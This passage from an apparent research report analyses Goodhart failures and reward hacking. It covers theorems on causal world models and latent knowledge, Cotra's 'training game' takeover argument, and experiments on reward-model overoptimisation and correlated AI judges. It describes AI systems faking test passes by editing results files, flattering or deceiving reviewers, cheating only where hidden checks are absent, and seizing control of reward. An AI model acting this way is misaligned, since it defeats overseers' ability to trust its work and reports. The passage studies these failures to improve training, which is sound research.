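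A goal can still be measured when no one has written it down. A company can pay experts to judge a few hundred programs without any formula for good software. If it increases the optimisation pressure in small steps and repeats the audit at each one, it can notice when the goal stops improving. It learns this only after passing the point where improvement stopped, which is tolerable for a coding assistant in a test environment but much less so for a system whose mistakes are irreversible. Even a measured decline can be hard to interpret. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed one case, with a goal between 0 and 1 and log-normal errors, in which the goal value seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, although they caution that the numerical result may not be reliable.

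Maier and colleagues also claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation does harm, is a plausible default for general-purpose systems. The support for this claim is weaker. It rests on the idea that error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out, which is reasonable but does not establish how fast the error grows. The theorems they cite cover a few families of distributions, and the rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed. When errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded goal, there is no point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether these conditions hold, and adding more judges of the same kind will not help.

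## Theory of causes and incentives: broad competence and the shared scorer

An assistant that edits files and runs programs changes the world that its scorer measures. Whether it serves the goal depends on both its knowledge of cause and effect and what it tries to cause.

Suppose careful programming teams keep detailed logs, and their software also crashes less often. An assistant trying to make software reliable notices the correlation and adds log messages to every project. The software crashes as often as before, because the teams' care had produced both the logs and the reliability. This assistant pursued the goal but made a causal mistake by treating a correlate of reliability as a cause. A different assistant, trained on the pass rate, discovers that the scorer reads the results from a file the assistant can edit, and writes "all passed" there. It is right that the edit raises the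 score, but it has bypassed the goal.

If broad training improves a system's causal knowledge, it should reduce causal failures in which the system wrongly expects that raising a proxy will advance the goal. But the same knowledge makes it easier to find ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, so it may also equip the system to cause that kind of failure deliberately.

### What low regret requires

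Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a certain kind of broad competence requires causal knowledge. They describe a decision problem with a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing how variables influence each other and the associated probabilities. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. A distribution shift is an intervention in the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random among several such changes.

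If an agent has zero regret under every shift of this kind, then in almost all environments its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its utility. If its regret is at most a small δ, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The approximate model may lack weak causal links.

The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent's best decision flips. In an example made up for this report, an assistant must decide whether to page an engineer about a web server whose state it can't see. It earns 1 for paging when the server is failing or for staying quiet when the server is healthy, and 0 otherwise. Heavy traffic and failures tend to occur together. Traffic may be overloading the server, or failures may be creating traffic because users keep reloading the page. An experimenter who sees only the assistant's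 decisions wants to know which explanation it has learned.

The experimenter first tells the assistant that somebody has forced traffic to be heavy, and the assistant pages. The experimenter then describes a lottery. With probability q somebody forces traffic to be heavy, and otherwise somebody forces the server to be healthy. The assistant should page when q is 1 and stay quiet when q is 0. If forced heavy traffic leads to failure with probability p, the chance of failure in the lottery is pq, and the best decision flips where

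pq = 1/2

An assistant that flips at q = 0.625 therefore acts as if p were 0.8. A similar lottery with light traffic might reveal a failure probability of 0.1. The difference means that the assistant treats traffic as a cause of failures. If it had learned that failures cause traffic, forcing the traffic would not change the probability of failure. The general proof repeats this procedure for each variable in turn, working backwards from the utility.

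The experimenter can estimate p less precisely when the agent is imperfect. If the assistant may lose up to 0.05 in expected utility, it can flip anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the experimenter learns only that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt also ran their procedure on 1,000 small random environments and found, as expected, that higher regret made the reconstructed models less accurate.

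The theorem has demanding assumptions. The shifts must reach every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe, and the best policy must depend on how those variables are distributed. The agent's decision must not influence any variable that affects its utility. This last assumption fits a system that labels images better than one that edits files, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to systems of the second kind. The theorem covers "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned ones, such as an environment where a variable changes how much outcomes vary but never their average. The theorem also assumes the agent is told which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that isn't told needs to know at least as much.

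The theorem gives some reason to expect that training on a broad range of situations reduces causal mistakes, but only if the situations vary in the right way. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new domains involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, which data from a single unaltered environment generally can't solve without further assumptions. A million more projects like the old ones would give a very precise estimate of the correlation between logs and reliability but wouldn't reveal its cause, while a few hundred projects in which a script had added the logs at random would. The theorem also shows only that an agent with low regret must have causal knowledge, and doesn't guarantee that broad training will produce such an agent.

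### Agents that act in steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change what happens next. The agent acts in a finite, fully observed environment where the rules never change and every state is reachable from every other. It receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

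The proof gives the agent goals of the form "do this or do that". Its choice reveals which alternative it is likelier to achieve, and enough such choices reveal how the environment works. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 when goals have up to 11 steps and 0.07 when they have up to 101. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it succeeds perfectly. A variety of short tasks therefore cannot replace tasks that require a sequence of steps.

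The bound is weak for rare events. With 101 steps and δ = 0.1, an event of probability 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, five times its probability. If a test runner mistakenly awards full marks once in a thousand runs, an assistant could be highly competent by this standard without having learned that the fault exists. A broadly competent assistant thus seems more likely to have learned a scorer's ordinary workings than its rare bugs.

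### A model of the scorer serves any aim

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the reconstructed model covers everything that influences the agent's utility. If that utility is a training score, the model includes the scorer: the test runner, the results file and the tastes of any human reviewer. Varying these parts during training pushes a system to learn what each contributes to the score. Keeping them fixed weakens that pressure, but any exploit the system finds will then work everywhere.

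Knowing how a score is produced doesn't determine what a system pursues. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function defined on the environment's variables. Suppose two assistants share an accurate model of their workplace, in which a repaired program passes its tests, the test runner records the passes in a file, and the scorer reads the file. Both can predict that editing the file would raise the score. An assistant that pursues working software has no use for the edit, though it might report the security hole, while for one that pursues the score, the edit is the easiest way to succeed.

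The theorems therefore support only half of the worry about bypassing. They imply that a broadly competent system is likely to know how its scorer works, but they take the system's aim as given. That aim depends on the training feedback and on which policy the training process finds among those that fit the feedback.

### Honest answers and approved answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether feedback on behaviour can determine a system's aim. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.

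In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a system learns to label code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer checks the labels. After training, the system has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. It could have learned to report whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would believe. They call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

One of their theorems concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the system's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the verdict. Suppose 90% of the programs with some unusual pattern contain a timing bug, but the engineer doesn't know about the bug and approves 95% of them. Answering "correct" then scores 0.95 on average and answering "faulty" scores 0.05, so every system that maximises its training score will give the dishonest answer. Random errors do much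 less harm. If the engineer recognises the bug but records the wrong verdict one time in ten, "faulty" scores 0.82 on average, and the honest answer is still the better choice.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training, so both earn a full score. If the training strategy does not favor one system over another when both perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator. The proof constructs a simulator with an accurate model of the world and shows that it would pass.

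The theorem depends mostly on the indifference assumption, under which a training strategy may return any top-scoring system, including a bad one if one exists. Real training favours some equally high-scoring solutions over others because of the network's design, its starting point and the order of the examples. The theorem does not address whether these biases favour honesty. It rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, which is a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, and does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internal workings.

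Friedl and colleagues also make the developer's task easier by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that questions are unambiguous, and that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to train. The theorem about learnable mistakes has the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's result, including the one on decisions that affect the environment. Friedl and colleagues report that later work has partly lifted that one. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on any of these restrictions.

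Together, the two theorems show a limit to what training on a broader range of situations can achieve. Adding code that the engineer can judge correctly leaves fewer cases where an honest system and a simulator could differ unnoticed. But adding code that the engineer systematically misjudges makes the simulator score strictly better than the honest system, so training then favors the simulator, which was previously only one of several systems it might have produced.

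### Where proxy and goal must disagree

Perhaps a developer could find a proxy that never rewards the wrong behaviour, even if it is cruder than the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility. It defines a proxy as unhackable over a set of policies if the proxy and the goal never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so if the goal ranks three policies A, B and C in that order, a proxy that rates A and B equally and C lower is unhackable.

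Such proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that they essentially disappear when the set contains a continuous range of policies in which every small change is possible. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or rate them all the same. The set of all policies that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, contains such a range, so it has no crude but safe proxy.

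A policy's expected reward is a sum over situations and actions. Each term is the reward for an action in a situation times how often the policy takes that action there. The proxy and the goal are both linear in these frequencies, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ at all, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

An original calculation suggests how much this matters. Let θ be the angle between the two directions. Among random small changes that raise the proxy, a fraction θ/180° lowers the goal. If cos θ is 0.99, θ is 8.1° and the fraction is 4.5%. But an optimiser that always moves in the proxy's steepest direction of increase also improves the goal, as long as θ is below 90° and the policy has room to move that way. It can lower the goal once the policy reaches a limit on what is possible and has to move along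 that limit, as in Garrabrant's disc.

The theorem thus proves that harmful improvements in the proxy exist, but not that training finds them. Averaging proxies with independent errors reduces the angle, but not to zero. Training on a broad range of tasks also makes a system more capable, so it can carry out policies that it couldn't before. A proxy may be safe for an assistant that can only write short programs but unsafe for one that can also rewrite the test runner.

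### What many different tasks have in common

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) makes the best-known argument that training will find such policies. It describes a fictional company, Magma, that uses reinforcement learning on human feedback and other performance measures to train a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, such as software development, novel-writing, games and forecasting. This setup is very close to broad training with a shared measurement channel.

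In Cotra's argument, the variety of tasks gives Alex a general understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans. Alex also comes to understand its own situation, including how its training works and how its human judges think. The judges make systematic errors, so deceiving them would on many occasions earn a higher rating than being honest. Alex can recognise these occasions, and training pushes it to use them. It therefore learns to look safe and helpful at all times while manipulating its judges when that raises its rating. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

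In the laboratory, the damage is limited to flattery and exaggerated claims of success. After deployment, copies of Alex do research on a scale that humans can't follow, and they can also raise their reward by falsifying records, threatening people or seizing control of the reward itself. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models, this kind of training scales to transformative AI, and companies take only basic safety precautions. She does not claim that all three assumptions hold, and she expects real development to be slower and more divided among specialised models.

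Whether systematic errors lead to a general strategy depends on what the tasks share. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that if rewards are wrong in a consistent way across many tasks, training will keep reinforcing the same unwanted goal. They also argue that a system could learn a goal tied to the feedback process itself, because feedback accompanies reward on every task.

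A general strategy can also exploit scorers' errors when those errors are independent. Averaging over tasks removes only fixed habits. Learning a separate exploit for each task is hard, but a system that can reason about scorers needs only one rule, which is to work out how the answer will be scored and give the answer that scores best. Following that rule can lead to flattery on one task and hard-coded outputs on another.

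### The price of an exploit

An original example illustrates the role of sharing. Let a behaviour's difficulty measure how hard it is for training to produce, such as the number of training steps or the share of the network's capacity it needs. Real skill has a difficulty of 10 units per task, and an exploit has a difficulty of 50 units. Either one earns full marks.

| Situation | Cost of real skill on n tasks | Cost of exploiting | When exploiting is cheaper |
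|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit works on every task | 10n | 50 | Beyond 5 tasks |
| Each task needs its own exploit | 10n | 50n | Never |
| The tasks are divided among s unlike scorers | 10n | 50s | When scorers cover more than 5 tasks each on average |
| One general method of exploiting, plus 5 per task to adapt it | 10n | 50 + 5n | Beyond 10 tasks |
| One exploit works everywhere, but each new skill costs 20% less than the last | Always below 50 | 50 | Never |

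The number of tasks per scorer matters more than the total number of tasks. If a hundred tasks share one scorer, real skill takes 1,000 units to learn, while the exploit still takes 50. If every task needs its own exploit, learning the exploits takes five times as many units as learning real skill, however many tasks there are.

Using different scorers is therefore an obvious remedy, but a developer needs many of them. Dividing a hundred tasks among ten scorers raises the effort needed to exploit them to 500, which is still half the effort that real skill requires. Twenty scorers would remove the advantage of exploiting them. The scorers also have to be independent, since twenty reward models that all reward the same flattery are effectively one scorer. If a system learns a general method of exploiting scorers, variety helps only to the extent that adapting the method to each scorer takes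 effort.

An important objection to this argument, illustrated in the last row of the table, is that real skills transfer too. An assistant that has learned to read error messages in Python needs less training to read them in Java, and general reasoning helps with nearly everything. If each additional skill takes 20% less training than the one before, the total never reaches 50, so learning the exploit never takes less training than learning the skills. Broad training favours whichever behaviour transfers better, so the argument from diverse tasks is strongest when real work differs greatly from task to task while the scoring stays the same.

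The example also compares totals, whereas training proceeds in small steps. Learning a real skill raises the score after 10 units, while an exploit of the results file may not raise it at all until the assistant can carry it out completely, after 50. Training will then tend to build real skill on easy tasks first, and once the assistant earns full marks on them, an exploit can't raise its score further. The danger is in tasks that are too hard for the assistant, where real skill might take 500 units or be out of reach, and the assistant can score only by cheating.

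Developers can also include tasks that penalise the exploit. Suppose 20 of the hundred tasks have a hidden check that detects edits to the results file. Each success earns 1 point, and each detected edit loses 4. Editing the file on every task then earns 80 points and loses 80, for a total of 0, while real skill earns 100. These 20 tasks are distinguishing cases, and they also discourage the exploit on the other 80, provided the assistant can't tell which tasks have the check.

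If the system can tell which tasks have the check, it may work honestly on those 20 and cheat on the rest. This takes 200 units for the real skills and 50 for the exploit, plus whatever it takes to recognise the check. Full honesty takes 1,000 units, so the mixed strategy requires less unless recognition takes more than 750. Cotra similarly argues that giving a large negative reward to a model caught trying to seize control would probably make it more patient and calculating. The penalised tasks should therefore look as much like the others as possible, but a broadly competent system is likely to be better at spotting any remaining difference.

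### Does a trained system pursue its score?

An easy exploit may dominate a system's behaviour even if the system has no interest in scores. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems generally do not pursue reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces the computations that led to an action. When an assistant earns high scores by repairing software, training strengthens its habits of finding faults and checking repairs. This can happen without the assistant representing the score, let alone valuing it. If it later learns that it can edit the results file, the repair habits that guide its decision give it no reason to do so.

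Turner's argument is a good reply to the claim that a system will aim at the score simply because all its tasks have one. It is less reassuring when exploits occur during training. If the assistant edits the results file while exploring and gets full marks, the algorithm reinforces the editing just as it would reinforce a real repair. On this account, much depends on whether the assistant ever finds the exploit, and training on more tasks makes that more likely. If it has a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once is 1% with ten tasks and 63% with a thousand. If all the tasks have the same scorer, one discovery may be enough for the exploit to spread to other tasks, although experiments are needed to show how far this actually happens.

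Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to compare these views in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a system's motivations as patterns that gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads to reinforcement. A desire for high scores fits this description well, as do a long-term aim that the system can serve by scoring well for now and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All of them can lead to the same actions in training, so selection on behaviour alone doesn't favour one over the others. Friedl and colleagues found the same ambiguity between honesty and agreement with an evaluator.

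The order in which an assistant learns things may help determine whether it learns to follow instructions or to seek high ratings. Early in training, it is too weak to fool its reviewers, so following their instructions is the best way to earn a high rating. It also sees the instructions directly, but may not yet have a concept of a rating. By the time it can deceive anyone, it may already have a settled disposition to do what people ask. But as training continues, each task on which a misleading answer earns a higher rating than a faithful one weakens that disposition a little. A broad set of difficult tasks rated by the same fallible reviewers can contain many such tasks.

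## Experiments with more training data and more judges

An experiment on Goodhart's law has to measure the goal as well as the proxy, but asking people to rate every answer at every stage of training is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a large reward model's scores as the goal. Several later experiments on reward models use the same design.

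### A reward model in place of the goal

Gao and his co-authors replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value of an answer. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons as proxies for the gold model. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

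They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score R, counted from the original model's average, followed two simple curves:

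Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the useful amount of optimisation and the greatest possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

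Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so d is not a fair way to compare the two. Penalising the divergence, as developers usually do, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

### Reading the four failures from two coefficients

If regressional Goodhart were the only problem and the noise followed a bell curve, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional failure. They attribute the eventual decline, and so most of β, to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Causal failure, in their broad sense, would look much like regressional failure in these curves. They expect no adversarial failure from models this weak, but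 warn that the curves might no longer hold once models become capable of it.

This mapping is plausible, but it is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, not a separate measurement of each mechanism. Errors that depend on the goal can also stop the gold score from rising, as in the noisy-band example from Kwa and colleagues. The researchers say only that the decline must come from unusual noise or from some non-regressional failure.

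The design also limits which failures can occur. The language model only writes answers for a separate program to score, so it has no results file to overwrite or tests to delete. The experiment can reveal regressional failure and some extremal failure by comparison with a known gold score, but it cannot show how often a policy would tamper with its scorer if it could.

It also leaves out the mistakes of human raters, since the gold model is right by definition. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy trained on such feedback learns the raters' mistakes. More comparisons from the gold model bring a proxy closer to the goal, but if raters share a bias, more of their comparisons can make the proxy reproduce it more closely.

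### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, so size mainly affected the decline. If the decline is extremal, larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same, and the gold score peaked after nearly the same amount of optimisation. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that more capable models will exploit proxies more, but the experiment covered only two sizes, and neither model could interfere with the scoring.

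More preference data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. The benefit came from new information rather than extra training steps, since training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it at all.

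It probably also matters where the new data comes from. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds and, before each round, trains a new reward model on answers from the current policy. Under some simplifying assumptions, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning implies that this raises the final gold score by

βd log k

The α term does not change, so fresh comparisons from the region the optimiser has reached should reduce extremal failure but leave regressional failure as it was. This agrees with the example of the straight line through a curve, where audits helped only if they extended far enough. However, the prediction comes from the fitted curve, and the researchers did not run the repeated rounds.

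*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found a clearer pattern for training data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The preference data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand, including code, mathematics and many other topics. Variety and quantity grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

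The researchers used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle which logarithmic formula is right for that proxy. The results for the larger proxies favour √(log M) when the labels contain no noise.

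Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the gain. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy's divergence from the original model is at most K. The gain is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Too little optimisation or too little data can limit the gain. Comparing n answers produces a divergence of about log n − 1, so the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of preference data, but the gain grows much more slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand preference comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain the data allows by about 38%.

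These results are for stopping at the best point, which Aouad and colleagues found using the gold score. A developer without that score might continue past the peak. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, which can move further from the data.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't fully determine how well it will work as a training target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their verdicts as text, using a gold model trained on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It points out that it matters which pairs of answers a proxy and the gold model disagree on, as well as how often they disagree, because some pairs affect training more than others. The policy also produces different pairs as it changes, and a fixed test isn't updated to include them.

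Pooling data from many sources does not guarantee a better judge either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training a separate reward model on each of almost all the popular open preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. All of these models had lower average test scores than one trained on a curated mixture. The comparison did not test the models under hard optimisation, so it is only indirect evidence about Goodhart failures, but it is a reason not to equate the number of comparisons with the breadth of the judge.

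### Reward models with different beginnings

Another way to broaden the judge is to train several reward models and combine their scores, forming an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) investigated how different the members need to be. A language model is first pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on a narrower task. Both stages involve random choices, controlled by a number called the seed. The team pretrained five models with different seeds at each of three sizes, so that each had different starting parameters and saw a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned every model five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds.

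The resulting 25 reward models of each size were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones, which scored summaries of Reddit posts, had an average accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of many summaries, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks much lower than reward models from the same run did. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed still shared many errors.

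The ensembles had five members each. In best-of-n sampling for the summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy this often:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Ensembles of reward models with different fine-tuning seeds removed about a seventh of the single model's losses, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds removed about a third. Under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, the evaluation score fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that had different pretraining seeds. The method of combining the scores made little difference.

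Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but it was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and could share its mistakes. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those preferences. Ensembles still beat single reward models under PaLM 2's evaluation. However, this evaluation also revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, some of which the larger reward model had not detected.

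Some exploits survived in every kind of ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened after training against three of the five members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

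Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moved the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The theoretical example of sixteen teams that each fit a straight line to a curve has the same structure. Using different seeds helps where the data allows the reward models to give different scores, but not where the data and the training method lead them all to the same mistake.

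Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, get a similar result with a newer method. They train one reward model that contains eight "experts", which are copies of part of its network. One expert handles every input and the others specialise, and the method then averages them into a single network. In reinforcement learning with a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the better versions of this method generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models with different seeds. Gold scores still declined after peaking, but they ended well above those for an ordinary reward model. Because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, the experiment can't detect errors that come from the data.

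### How often AI judges err together

Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models as judges, and models from different companies might seem more independent than models with different seeds. Several studies from 2026 measure how strongly these judges' errors correlate. They convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges, using the same formula that Afrin and Shihab apply to panels.

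*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Most of the questions asked whether one statement follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong about 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% as a panel. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

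In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, includes a similar measurement and counts each combination of model and prompt as a judge.

| Panel | Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
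| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Using models from different companies helps, but their errors are still correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The gap was smaller in Kohli's panel, at 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. More complex voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one dataset but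 did worse than a simple majority on another.

The strongest judges had the most correlated errors, but two of them were still both wrong less often than two weaker judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each wrong about 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, two such judges are both wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Two of the small open models, with error rates of about 34% and a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong about 16% of the time. A developer should therefore prefer the strong judges but expect little from adding a second one, because it repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

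The errors of strong and weak judges correlated at only 0.07, so the mixed panel has the highest effective number of judges in the table. However, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough to make up for the noise they bring.

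Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the measured correlation, because judges who answer correctly would all appear to make the same error. Kohli restricted the analysis to questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the correlation for the small models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Most of the correlation therefore seems to come from errors the judges actually share.

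Human judges appear to be more independent of one another than AI judges. In Kohli's data, ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people, since their majority defined the correct answer. But it suggests that adding a few human reviews could improve an AI panel more than adding several models would.

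### Training against a crowd

These correlations come from ordinary questions that weren't chosen to fool the judges, so they may understate the error the judges share on the answers that training eventually finds. An exploit that works on most of the judges in a panel raises the average score more than one that works on a single judge.

Better judges delay this failure but don't necessarily prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares policies trained against small judges that reason before giving a verdict with policies trained against small judges that don't. The much larger gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. The gold score fell to a very low level when the training judge didn't reason, while it peaked higher and declined less when the judge did.

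Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a crowd of judges directly in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "yes". At first, with the model acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers.

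When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times alongside emphatic claims that it had to be correct. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked.

They then replaced the single evaluator with four: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward, now the average over the four, became noticeably smoother, as expected when independent errors cancel. But accuracy collapsed late in training just as before, because the model again found empty solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. The reward averaged log probabilities, so a single evaluator that gave "yes" a probability near zero would have pulled it far down. These solutions therefore had to avoid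 strong rejection by any evaluator as well as win approval.

The crowd of evaluators reduced regressional noise but not the error its members shared. The exploit is harder to classify. It fits extremal failure because the solutions were far from anything the evaluators normally see, but it also comes close to causal failure because the model had learned to write text that produces approval without solving the problem. The model could have found the exploit by trial and error, so this isn't evidence that it understood its evaluators.

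Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small fraction of the problems worked better than adding three judges. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They think the known answers anchored the evaluator's notion of correctness. The form of the reward may also have helped, as a calculation made for this report illustrates. Suppose that when the evaluator doesn't have the correct answer, an empty solution raises the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.99, which raises the reward by 0.04. If the evaluator has the correct answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.001, the empty solution lowers the reward by almost 7. Even if this happens on only 1% of problems, the expected loss of about 0.07 exceeds the gain.

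The problems with known answers are distinguishing cases, and the model being trained could not identify them because only the evaluator saw the answers. Such cases are easy to produce in grade-school mathematics, where every problem has a single number as its answer. A developer who wants the same protection for long reports or large software projects would need reliable judgments on at least some of them.

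## Experiments with small agents in varied environments

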